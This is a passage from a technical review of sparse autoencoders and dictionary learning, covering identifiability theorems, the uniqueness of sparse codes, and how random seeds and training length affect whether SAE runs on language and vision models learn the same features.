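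The penalty was this severe partly because Lewicki and Olshausen required almost noise-free reconstruction. An SAE's reconstruction error is larger anyway, so small independent changes to its atoms may do less harm. Still, a high matched cosine doesn't guarantee that the atoms of one run could replace those of another.

### As many filters as dimensions, and more

In theory, the seed should not matter for an older method, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA treats each input as a mixture of statistically independent sources and is used to find a linear transformation that separates them. In its standard form, there are as many sources as dimensions. The mixture then determines the sources, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

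Two sources are enough to see why. Rescale the data so that all directions have variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated. This removes every ambiguity except a rotation. Let both sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, which is zero for a Gaussian. A direction at an angle θ to the first source then has excess kurtosis

κ (cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ)

A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. If both sources follow this distribution, κ is 3 along either source and falls to 1.5 halfway between them, so it reaches its maximum only along the true directions. If both sources are Gaussian, the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

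Even when the data determine the right dictionary, an algorithm that starts from a random point may not reach it. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) gives an algorithm for sparse sources that, with enough data, finds the dictionary with high probability, up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. The paper assumes that the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions, and that each entry of the code is independently non-zero with a probability below one third and has a Gaussian value when it is non-zero. The proof relies on showing that, with high probability, the objective has no local optima apart from the correct solutions.

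They also tried real photographs, dividing each into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and training a dictionary of 64 perpendicular atoms from 100 random starts. The final values of the L1 objective differed by less than 0.1%. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015), the companion paper, reports equally close values for a different algorithm that doesn't require perpendicular atoms.

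Sun and colleagues take the nearly equal objective values as a sign that the runs may all reach a global optimum, which is plausible. But two dictionaries whose tilings are shifted relative to each other could also have nearly equal values. The experiment makes bad local optima unlikely for these dictionaries, but it doesn't show whether the runs learn the same atoms.

When there are more filters than dimensions, the ICA argument no longer applies directly, because rescaling the data doesn't reduce the problem to a rotation. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) extends ICA to this case and chooses among the possible codes for an input by assuming that sparse ones are more probable. Having several possible codes for an input doesn't by itself make the dictionary ambiguous. The fixed lists of parts in the artificial images show that overlapping filters can still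 be recoverable.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines overcompleteness relative to the effective dimension of the input. By this definition, Olshausen and Field's 192 filters are overcomplete even though a patch has 256 pixels, because they had filtered the images in a way that weakened the finest patterns. A sharp cut-off at the same frequency would have left only about 120 dimensions.

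Extra filters mostly make the tiling denser. When Lewicki and Olshausen increased the number of filters from 144 to 288, the lowest of three frequency bands stayed at 4 filters, while the middle band grew from 23 to 78 and the highest from 117 to 206. Doubling the number of atoms on a circle halves the gaps between them, but image filters vary in at least four ways (two coordinates of position, an angle and a frequency), so halving all the gaps would take about 16 times as many filters. A heavily overcomplete dictionary can therefore still have gaps large enough to allow a visibly different tiling.

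The larger dictionary coded images less efficiently. Coding 8 × 8 patches took an estimated 6.28 bits per pixel with 128 filters, against 4.69 with 64. Lewicki and Olshausen think this is probably because their model treats the coefficients as independent, which becomes less accurate as the dictionary grows. ICA's identifiability depends on the same assumption, which is therefore least realistic for large dictionaries, where a guarantee of identifiability would be most useful.

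Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that new types of filter, unlike Gabor functions, emerge as the number of dictionary elements approaches ten times the number of input dimensions. The larger dictionaries reached the same reconstruction quality with a lower L1 norm. The claim that different runs learn the same kind of filters therefore applies to runs with dictionaries of similar size.

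It is also unclear whether edges are the true parts of images. In *Sparse coding in practice*, Chennubhotla and Jepson consider images of two pixels, which have the same brightness if they fall on the same object and vary independently if a boundary runs between them. These images have three underlying directions, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Sparse coding found all three when it had three filters, but produced edge-like mixtures of them when it had two. Similarly, for five-pixel images made from nine components, nine filters recovered the components, but when only five were learned, they looked like edges. Different runs might therefore all learn edge filters because the dictionary is too small to represent the true parts separately.

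### How far the comparison with SAEs holds

An SAE with an L1 penalty minimises essentially the same objective as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model, but its dictionary is usually much more overcomplete. The GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues have about 21 atoms per dimension, twice the ratio at which Olshausen saw new types of filter. The continuous concepts that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama could also have shifted tilings that score almost equally well on the objective.

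The codes, however, come about in different ways. Up to constant factors, Olshausen and Field let the coefficients of each patch follow

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/s) S′(aᵢ/s)

until they stopped changing. Here bᵢ measures how well filter i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between filters i and j. Suppose two filters of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9 and the patch is identical to the first. The matches are 1 and 0.9. But once the first coefficient reaches 1, the middle term subtracts 0.9 from the drive to the second, which leaves nothing to activate it.

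An SAE computes all its latents in a single pass, so an active latent can't cancel the input to its neighbours in this way. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, TopK with k = 2 keeps both latents in the example. Training can improve on this by making the second encoder row perpendicular to the first atom. But in an overcomplete dictionary, the other atoms generally span the whole space, so no non-zero row is perpendicular to all of them. Densely overlapping tilings that have a low loss under iterative coding may therefore have a high loss in an SAE.

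Olshausen and Field continually adjusted the length of each filter so that all coefficients kept the same variance, which prevents any filter from becoming permanently inactive. A plain SAE has no such rule, so two runs can differ in which latents remain in use, as well as in how those latents divide up the data.

Researchers know in advance that image filters vary continuously in position, angle and frequency. They can plot any filter by these values and see that two dictionaries cover the same range with slightly different filters. They have no comparable map for a language model's activations. If an atom from one run has a cosine of only 0.5 with its counterpart in another, the cosine alone can't show whether the two are neighbouring points on one continuous concept or unrelated.

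Vision researchers could tolerate this kind of variation because their question concerned the whole population of filters. Olshausen and Field compared average bandwidths and proportions with those of simple cells, and their argument didn't require a particular filter to correspond to a particular cell. Interpretability researchers often need to draw conclusions about individual latents. For example, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent from an SAE to see how Gemma's spelling changed, and their conclusion was about that one latent. An SAE trained with another seed could match all the population statistics and still have no latent that plays the same role.

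## When sparse data do determine the dictionary: the uniqueness theorem and its conditions

Sparse data can determine an overcomplete dictionary, though rotated circles and shifted filters might suggest otherwise. Sparsity rules out most of the codes that such a dictionary allows for an input. A theorem about sparse coding shows that if every input is a sum of only a few atoms, and the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, only one dictionary fits, up to the order, sign and scale of its atoms. Song and colleagues note that earlier work often dismissed overcomplete dictionaries as inconsistent because no inverse exists.

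### When a sparse code is unique

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in the plane, e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. The vector (2, 1) then equals both 2e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + √2·a₃. Both codes are 2-sparse, so a limit of two active latents doesn't determine which is right, even though the dictionary is fixed.

The two codes exist because the atoms are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though not all the weights are zero. Here e₁ + e₂ − √2·a₃ = 0, and subtracting the weights in this sum from the first code gives the second. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 in this example, since no two of the atoms are parallel.

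Every k-sparse code is unique exactly when the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k. If two different k-sparse codes gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries, and the atoms weighted by those entries would sum to zero. Some set of at most 2k atoms would therefore be linearly dependent. Conversely, if such a set exists, some weighted sum of its atoms is zero, and moving terms across the equation to leave at most k on each side gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

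In d dimensions, any d + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and k can be at most d/2. This limit doesn't depend on the number of atoms. If you draw 16,384 atoms at random in 768 dimensions, any 768 of them are independent with probability one, so every code with up to 384 active latents is unique. Checking a particular dictionary is much harder because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues point out, so no known method is fast for every large dictionary.

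A dictionary can give every data point a unique sparse code without being the only dictionary that fits the data. Three atoms at 0°, 120° and 240° have a spark of only 3, but because an SAE's latents can't be negative, each point in the plane has just one code with at most two active latents. This is still true if we rotate the three atoms by any angle, so we can't tell from points spread over the plane which rotation produced them.

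### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition does determine the dictionary if the data are varied enough. Let C(m, k) be the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. For any k smaller than m, they construct a set of

k · C(m, k)²

k-sparse codes with the following property. Take any dictionary of m atoms with a spark above 2k and multiply it by these codes to produce data. If a rival dictionary of m atoms also reconstructs all the data exactly with k-sparse codes, its atoms are the original ones, up to order, sign and scale. The rival doesn't have to meet the spark condition itself.

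The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose that the data contain one multiple of each of the m original atoms. In the rival dictionary, each data point must also be a multiple of a single atom. Two points can't be multiples of the same rival atom, because two of the original atoms would then be parallel. The m points therefore use all m rival atoms, and each rival atom is parallel to a different original atom.

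For k = 2, a single data point no longer determines an atom, but all the points built from the same pair of atoms lie in one plane. Suppose there are 16 atoms, which make 120 pairs, and each pair has 240 data points, no two of them parallel. The rival dictionary also has only 120 pairs, so at least two of the 240 points from each original pair must be built from the same rival pair. Two vectors that aren't parallel determine a plane, so this rival pair spans the same plane as the original pair.

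The atoms lie along the lines where these planes meet. Each rival atom lies in every plane it spans with another rival atom, and these are all planes of the original dictionary. Any four original atoms are linearly independent, so two different original planes can share a line only if they share an atom, and the line then runs along that atom. The rival atom must therefore be parallel to that original atom. For larger k, the proof intersects k-dimensional subspaces in the same way and repeats until only lines remain.

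The ties in the earlier hand-worked examples are consistent with this result because each example fails one of its conditions. On the evenly filled circle, no finite dictionary has zero error with one active latent. In the quadrant, the two active latents exceed the limit of d/2, which is one in two dimensions.

Hillar and Sommer's count covers the worst case. If the latent values are random, k + 1 data points for each combination of k atoms are enough, with probability one. Any k atoms of a rival dictionary span at most k dimensions, so they can produce k + 1 random data points only if those points were all built from the same k original atoms. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein reached the same count earlier, but they assumed that the rival dictionary also meets the spark condition and that its codes satisfy several further requirements.

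| Version of the theorem | Sufficient number of data points | m = 16, k = 3 | m = 16,384, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed codes | k · C(m, k)² | 940,800 | about 10³⁶³ |
| Random latent values | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | 2,240 | about 10¹⁸² |

Song and colleagues simulated the smaller case, in 8 dimensions, where TopK SAEs matched the true atoms at 0.97 with only 50,000 data points. So 940,800 points are sufficient but not necessary. The random version fits the simulation better, because it requires only four points for each of the 560 combinations, and 50,000 random points give each combination about 89.

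### Noise and missing combinations

Both versions assume perfect reconstruction. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the theorem to noisy data. If another dictionary of the same size reconstructs every data point to within a small enough error ε, its atoms lie within Cε of the original ones after reordering and rescaling. The constant C is larger when the atoms are closer to being linearly dependent or when some occur only weakly.

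The case k = 1 shows how the threshold behaves. Let every atom have length 1 and appear alone with strength 1. Then C is 1, and the threshold is

√((1 − c)/2)

where c is the highest absolute cosine between two atoms. For perpendicular atoms this gives 0.71. The threshold can't be any higher, because at an error of 0.71 a single atom halfway between two original ones can stand in for both. This is the solution in which Tang and colleagues' example could get stuck. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.22.

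Spark doesn't capture this difference, because it only measures exact dependence. If you tilt the third atom of the first example slightly into a third dimension, by replacing (1, 1) with (1, 1, 0.01) before scaling, the three atoms become independent. The vector (2, 1, 0) then has only one exact code, but the other code misses it by 0.01, so a little noise makes the two codes indistinguishable. Stronger conditions, such as restricted isometry, rule out such near-dependence. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that researchers don't yet understand well whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet these conditions.

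Garfinkle and Hillar also showed that the data need not include every combination of k atoms, but the combinations that occur must single out each atom. This means that the combinations containing a given atom have no other atom in common. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a 4 × 4 grid and the only combinations are the four rows and four columns, each atom is the only one that its row and column share. These eight combinations can replace all 1,820 possible combinations of four atoms.

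This structure also gives some protection if the SAE has too many latents. With 20 latents for the grid's 16 atoms, the theorem still guarantees that the SAE recovers at least 12 of the atoms, up to the noise.

Even with fewer combinations, the sufficient number of data points can still be huge, because the proof allows the rival dictionary to use any k of its atoms for each data point. With 16,384 atoms on a ring and only runs of 64 neighbours as combinations, the sufficient number is about 10¹⁸⁷. Garfinkle and Hillar leave open how many data points are necessary. In their simulations with small sets of combinations, the probability of success came close to one with a small fraction of the sufficient number.

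The requirement that combinations single out each atom is harder to relax. Suppose that a feature b occurs only together with a, as in the absorption example. Every combination containing b then also contains a. An input with strengths s and t can be rewritten as

s·a + t·b = (s − t)·a + t·(a + b)

so a dictionary with a + b in place of b reconstructs the data equally well and needs no more active atoms. If latents can't be negative, this works as long as a is at least as strong as b. More data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity. The word "short" always starts with S, so no amount of text will contain the first feature without the second.

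### From the theorem to TopK autoencoders

Song and colleagues use the theorem to explain how two TopK SAEs trained on the same data could end up with the same dictionary. They need three conditions. The codes must be exactly k-sparse, which the TopK rule enforces. The reconstruction error must be close to zero on data with sufficiently varied combinations. And the encoder must approximately recover a code from the vector that the decoder builds from it:

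E(Df) ≈ f for every k-sparse code f

where E now stands for the whole encoder, including the TopK step.

If this third condition, the round trip, holds exactly, then the dictionary's spark is above 2k. If two different k-sparse codes produced the same vector, the encoder would return the same output for both, so it could recover at most one of them.

An ordinary SAE encoder can't exactly satisfy the round trip if its dictionary is overcomplete and k is at least 2. To recover an active latent's value regardless of the other latents' values, its encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every other atom active at the same time. Every pair of latents is active together in some k-sparse code, so the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix would have to be the identity. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 768-dimensional inputs, the identity has rank 16,384, but the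 product has rank at most 768.

An approximate round trip is enough to establish the spark condition. If the error in the recovered code is always less than about 71% of the code's length, two codes that share no active latents can't give the same vector, and this is the only case the proof has to exclude. Even this tolerance is hard for a single-layer encoder to meet. Suppose the atoms are random directions in 768 dimensions, the encoder rows equal the atoms, and 64 of 16,384 latents are active with value 1. The overlaps between atoms add random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.29 to every latent. With so many inactive latents, some reach high values by chance, and about 20 of the 64 that TopK picks are wrong. The error is then about 80% of the code's length. A trained encoder may do better, since its rows don't have to equal the atoms.

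A dictionary can have a high spark whatever the encoder, as a dictionary of random atoms does. A weak encoder matters mainly because it can prevent the SAE from reaching near-zero error even with the right dictionary.

In *Position*, the preprint of the same paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) claimed that the TopK training objective directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites. The published version is more cautious. It describes the variety of feature combinations as something finite observations can't verify, and treats a high PW-MCC on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, not a formal guarantee. The cautious version is better supported, because training can lower the reconstruction error but can't change which features occur together in the text.

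### The conditions in a language model

The GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 768 dimensions, 16,384 latents and k = 64, should easily meet the theorem's spark condition. The condition requires every set of 128 atoms to be linearly independent, and random atoms in this space have a spark of 769.

Real features aren't random directions, however. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a single plane, any three of them are linearly dependent, and the spark falls to 3. This need not be a problem under Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition, which only requires that the atoms in any two combinations that actually occur be independent when taken together. If each token involves at most one day, any two combinations contain at most two days between them, and any two days are independent.

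Song and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 500 million tokens, far too few for the theorem to guarantee a unique dictionary, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 latents out of 16,384. This shortfall alone doesn't show that the dictionary is ambiguous, because the small simulations needed far less data than the proofs require.

It matters more whether the combinations in the text single out each feature. Nobody can check this directly, because the true features are unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that one can instead check whether a finished solution's own atoms and codes satisfy the theorem's assumptions. If they do, the solution is unique up to the noise. No efficient way to do this check is known in general, and the codes of an SAE trained on ordinary text would fall far short of the required counts.

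The conditions on sparsity and reconstruction error are the ones that real SAEs most clearly fail to meet together. TopK limits each code to k active latents, even when the activation is a sum of more than k features. If an activation is a sum of 100 features, an SAE with k = 64 has to leave out or merge some of them, which causes reconstruction error.

As a rough calculation, suppose an SAE captures 90% of the variance. Its typical error is then √0.1 ≈ 0.32 times the length of the activation, measured from the mean. If 64 perpendicular latents contribute equally to a vector, each contributes 1/√64 ≈ 0.13 of its length. The error is about two and a half times as large as one latent's contribution, so another dictionary could represent several features wrongly without a noticeably larger error, and Garfinkle and Hillar's bound on noise is of little use with errors this large.

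The theorem doesn't cover SAEs with an L1 penalty either. Garfinkle and Hillar prove a second version for dictionaries that minimise the average number of active atoms, but an L1 penalty adds up latent values instead of counting active latents. Song and colleagues expect similar guarantees for these SAEs to need new techniques, partly because the number of active latents varies from input to input.

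Two other results are closer to practice in some respects, but they also make strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the SAE loss itself as the inputs approach one active feature at a time. If there are as many latents as features, this minimum is unique up to order. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive cosine, and a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 1,536 such directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives an identifiability theorem that doesn't require knowing the number of features in advance and identifies the smallest set that fits. The theorem allows more features than dimensions, but still requires a limit on how many features each data point contains.

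Even when the data determine the dictionary, training may not find it, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning algorithm will converge. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on 100,000 artificial data points, each made from five of 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions. Such random dictionaries satisfy the spark condition with high probability. But ordinary TopK SAEs had an average match score of only 0.48 with the true atoms and 0.57 with each other. Random atoms would score below 0.3.

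The reconstruction errors suggest that training caused the poor match, although there was far less data than the theorem requires and several dictionaries could in principle have fit it equally well. A variant that imposes an order on the latents matched the true atoms at 0.81, with less than a third of the ordinary SAEs' reconstruction error. The ordinary SAEs had therefore stopped at dictionaries clearly worse than the best one available, and different seeds had led them to different ones.

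## How random initialisation selects one solution, and what longer training changes

An SAE needs random starting weights because latents that start out identical stay identical. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For an input h with reconstruction ĥ, the squared error moves the decoder column dᵢ and the encoder row eᵢ of an active latent i in proportion to

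dᵢ: zᵢ (h − ĥ)

eᵢ: (dᵢ · (h − ĥ)) h

An inactive latent receives no update. Every term in these two expressions is either specific to latent i or shared by all latents, so two ReLU latents with equal weights and biases receive equal updates on every input and stay identical. With TopK, only an arbitrary rule for breaking ties could make them differ.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* initialises each atom as a random vector of length 1, copies it into the corresponding encoder row and sets all biases to zero. Paulo and Belrose also initialise the decoder as a copy of the encoder.

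### How a small lead grows

Suppose the inputs are two perpendicular features of length 1 that appear equally often, and a TopK SAE has two latents but lets only one fire at a time. Measure all angles from the first feature, so that the second lies at 90°. Latent 1 starts at 44° and latent 2 at 46°. To keep the arithmetic short, let each encoder row always equal its atom. If w is the winning atom and z = w · h is its value, one update is

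w ← w + 0.5 z (h − zw), rescaled to length 1

On the first feature, latent 1 has a value of 0.72 and latent 2 a value of 0.69. Latent 1 is only slightly higher, but it receives the whole update and turns 14° towards the feature. On the second feature, latent 2 is higher by the same margin and turns 14° the other way.

| Updates per latent | Latent 1 on the first feature | Latent 2 on the first feature | Total squared error |
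|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

After three updates, a lead of 0.02 has grown to more than 0.8. If the latents swap starting angles, latent 2 learns the first feature and latent 1 learns the second, so the dictionary contains the same atoms in a different order.

Training fails from some other starting directions, such as latent 1 at 45° and latent 2 at 225°. Latent 2 then points away from both features, so its value would be negative on either input, and it never fires or moves. Latent 1 has to cover both features, with a total squared error of 1 at any angle between the two, as in Tang and colleagues' example of a stuck run. If both latents start in random directions in the plane, at least one points away from both features in 7 out of 16 cases.

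Larger SAEs have many more latents, so one silent latent has little effect, and most training recipes include a method for trying to revive it. When a latent hasn't fired for more than 20 batches in a row, Gerasimov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss to train it to reconstruct what the active latents miss. The feature it learns therefore depends on what the other latents have already learned, so it still depends partly on the seed.

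### Flat directions and separate optima

When several dictionaries have the same loss, the initialisation determines which one a run reaches. On the evenly filled circle, rotating all three atoms together doesn't change the loss, so small training steps preserve their average angle. Training ends with the atoms evenly spaced, so you can calculate their final angles from their starting ones. Atoms that start at 10°, 100° and 260° end at about 3°, 123° and 243°, while those that start at 50°, 170° and 300° end at about 53°, 173° and 293°. The two runs have equal losses but a matched cosine of only 0.64.

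The rotation is a flat direction, meaning a continuous path through the weights along which the loss stays the same. Separate local optima have regions of higher loss between them. Their own losses can differ, as with the stuck solution above (error 1) and the correct one (error 0), or be equal, as with the two orderings of the correct dictionary. To move gradually from one ordering to the other, the latents would at some point have to coincide, or one would have to cover both features, and the error there would be at least 1.

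Some flat directions don't affect the atoms. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show in *Aligned Training* that an SAE with one latent and one input reconstructs perfectly only if the dot product of its encoder row and decoder column is 1. If the input and the decoder column are both (1, 0), the encoder row can be (1, t) for any t, so two runs can learn the same atom with different encoder rows. More varied data restrict the encoder row, but only weakly in directions where the activations hardly vary. These differences can lower Paulo and Belrose's count of shared features, which requires both the encoder row and the decoder column to match.

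The two papers also explain seed dependence slightly differently. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the loss, and suggest that TopK may increase it because its output jumps when one latent displaces another. Brzozowski and Chung describe several basins of equal loss, and different seeds end up in different basins. A better optimiser might make the runs agree if some basins have higher loss than others, but not if they are all equal.

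### Poor optima in theory

Sun and colleagues proved that a sparse coding objective has no local optima apart from the correct solutions, but their proof only covers dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Theorists have found that the SAE objective has many poor solutions.

Tang and colleagues consider every way of dividing the true features into groups, with one latent firing for each group. They prove that a grouping has a "partial minimum" with a positive loss if at least one group contains several features and some encoder can produce the grouping. At such a point, small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the loss. Four perpendicular features allow 14 such groupings, and ten allow 115,974. The result assumes features so rare that the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature.

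Training can sometimes escape a partial minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together may lower the error even when changing either alone doesn't. For example, if a single latent with encoder weight x and decoder weight y has to reconstruct the number 1, its error is (1 − xy)². At x = y = 0, changing either weight alone leaves the error at 1, but increasing both lowers it. Random variation between training batches can push a run away from such a point.

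The theorem also doesn't establish how often training ends at a partial minimum. In an artificial benchmark with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, Tang and colleagues found that a TopK SAE with 16,000 latents recovered 85% of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95. That SAE had 16 latents per feature, which made each feature more likely to be recovered, so training with smaller dictionaries could still get stuck in partial minima.

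*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) studies losses whose penalty approximates the number of active latents. In a simplified setting, it shows that some inputs give the SAE loss 2^d local minima. Such a number can arise when each of d latents can settle either near zero or near the value that fits the input. If the latents don't affect each other, every combination of these choices is a local minimum, so 20 latents give more than a million. With an L1 penalty and a fixed dictionary, however, finding the best code is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one. Learning the dictionary at the same time removes that guarantee.

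### Similar losses from different dictionaries

If seeds often led to optima of very different quality, the final losses would differ too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* gives figures for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. The study trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in each of three settings. The last column of the table gives the share of sampled pairs in which both the encoder rows and the atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

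| Setting | Unexplained variance, range over seeds | Active latents per token, range over seeds | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 0.104 to 0.105 | 552 to 554 | 20% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 0.096 | 221 to 225 | 52% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 0.045 | 76 to 77 | 79% |

In the first setting, the unexplained variance differs by about 1% between the best and the worst run, yet four out of five pairs match poorly. In the same setting, SAEs with atoms frozen at their random starting directions left 0.185 of the variance unexplained and used about twice as many latents per token as trained SAEs. Training therefore finds dictionaries far better than random ones, but different seeds produce different dictionaries with nearly the same loss.

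On some common quality measures, trained SAEs score about the same as partly random baselines. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained SAEs with baselines that fix the atoms or the activation patterns at random values, or that keep each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and trained SAEs scored 0.90. For editing the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72. A good score on these tests therefore doesn't show that training has moved the atoms far from their random starting values.

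Two runs can reach nearly the same loss even if neither has found an optimal dictionary. A large SAE's loss combines the errors of thousands of latents, so different latents can get stuck in poor positions in each run and still produce a similar total. Tang and colleagues studied a standard SAE for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 latents. They found that restarting its dead latents, the ones that no longer fired, in directions that the SAE reconstructed badly lowered the final loss. At least part of the loss in such runs therefore comes from latents that got stuck during training, not from a limit on how well any dictionary could do.

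### Starting weights or data order

A seed can set the order of the training data or the choice of samples, as well as the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose gave all their runs the same data in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues also used one sampling order for all runs, so the differences between runs in both studies must come from the starting weights. In the image-model comparison, the seed also determined the order of the tokens, so the differences can't be attributed to the starting weights alone. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed both the starting weights and the data samples, and still describe their training runs as robust across two seeds.

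An experiment can also fix the start and let other things vary. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) did this with archetypal SAEs, in which each atom must be a weighted average of fixed, typical data points. The usual recipe gives every run the same starting dictionary. When runs shared a start, the distance between them, measured as 1 minus the average best cosine, stayed at zero throughout training. With random starts, the distance was still about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. The constraint on the atoms was the same in both cases, so the shared start explains the perfect agreement.

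A shared seed may also have influenced comparisons between layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depend on this.

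This mechanism is plausible because each layer only partly changes the activations it receives, so SAEs on neighbouring layers train on similar data. If latent 500 starts with the same weights in both SAEs, it has an initial advantage over other latents on similar inputs and is likely to learn a similar feature. The shared seed may not explain every match, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2 features with a match in the next layer were mostly ones that reappear across seeds. Retraining one layer's Gemma Scope SAE from a new seed and repeating the matching would show how much of the agreement depends on the shared initialisation.

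### Training for longer

Even without exact ties, two runs can take much longer to agree than their loss takes to settle. Suppose the loss near its minimum is

½ (x² + 0.001 y²)

where x and y are two combinations of the weights and both start at 1. With gradient steps of size 0.1, x falls below 0.01 after 44 steps, but y needs about 46,000. By step 44 the loss has already dropped by 99.9%, so a plot of it would look finished, although y has barely moved. Two runs that started with different values of y would still disagree about it. If the coefficient of y were exactly zero, they would disagree forever.

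Liu measured a gap of this kind in SAEs for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, built to do arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss settled within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). At that point, the average best cosine between runs was no higher than for random dictionaries. It kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. Comparing these SAEs at epoch 20 would have suggested that their features depend entirely on the seed.

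Liu also tested SAEs for Pythia, a family of open language models. For one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, reproducibility had seemed to depend on dictionary size, but with enough training all sizes reached similar levels, 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. With 1,024-dimensional activations and dictionaries of at most about 10,000 atoms, this means an average best cosine of no more than about 0.65, so the runs still had not learned the same atoms.

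High agreement between runs early in training can be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without restarts. This is probably because restarts point latents at poorly reconstructed inputs, which are often the same in both runs, so the latents match before they have learned anything. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that longer training makes the decoder atoms of different runs more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do improves more slowly.

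Ordinary TopK SAEs for language models also become more similar across random initialisations as training continues. On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that the distance between two runs fell steadily to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. On the same model, Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds grew with training time. But after 8 billion tokens, two of their SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared only 42% of their latents by the strict two-sided count.

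Gerasimov and colleagues give the best estimate of how much instability remains after long training, because they varied its length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. They call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell early in training, reached 9.8% after 1 billion tokens and levelled off near 8% at 10 billion. Training ten times longer therefore cut the share by only about a fifth.

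Undertraining probably matters more for features that appear in some runs but not others. After 1 billion tokens, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and this share was still rising at 10 billion, but at a slowing rate. About 38% lay between this stable group and the unstable one at 1 billion tokens, so longer training can still make runs agree more after the unstable share has stopped falling.

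The remaining 8% was measured for one layer of one model, with one dictionary size and a cosine cut-off of 0.7. This result is not enough to tell whether the unstable features come from ties or from local optima, since longer training resolves neither. The apparent plateau could also be a very shallow slope, but on this evidence a noticeable difference would take far more than 10 billion tokens of training.

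## Retraining on language models: why one study finds 30% shared features and another a match of 0.80

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose first reported that two SAEs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shared only 30% of their features. Song and colleagues later reported that SAEs with the same TopK rule can reach an average matched cosine of about 0.80. A share of features and an average cosine aren't directly comparable. If every matched pair had a cosine of 0.69, the average would be 0.69, but the share of pairs passing a cut-off of 0.7 would be zero. The choice of measure explains only part of the gap, because the two studies also trained quite different SAEs.

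### A strict count on Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose ran their most detailed tests on Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds its output to the residual stream, the running list of activations that passes from layer to layer. The SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the output of the sixth MLP, using 8 billion tokens from the Pile, the dataset Pythia was also trained on.

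Two runs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree at a cosine of at least 0.7. The pairs fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. The poor matches are not purely random, since 0.33 is about twice what unrelated atoms would reach at this size.

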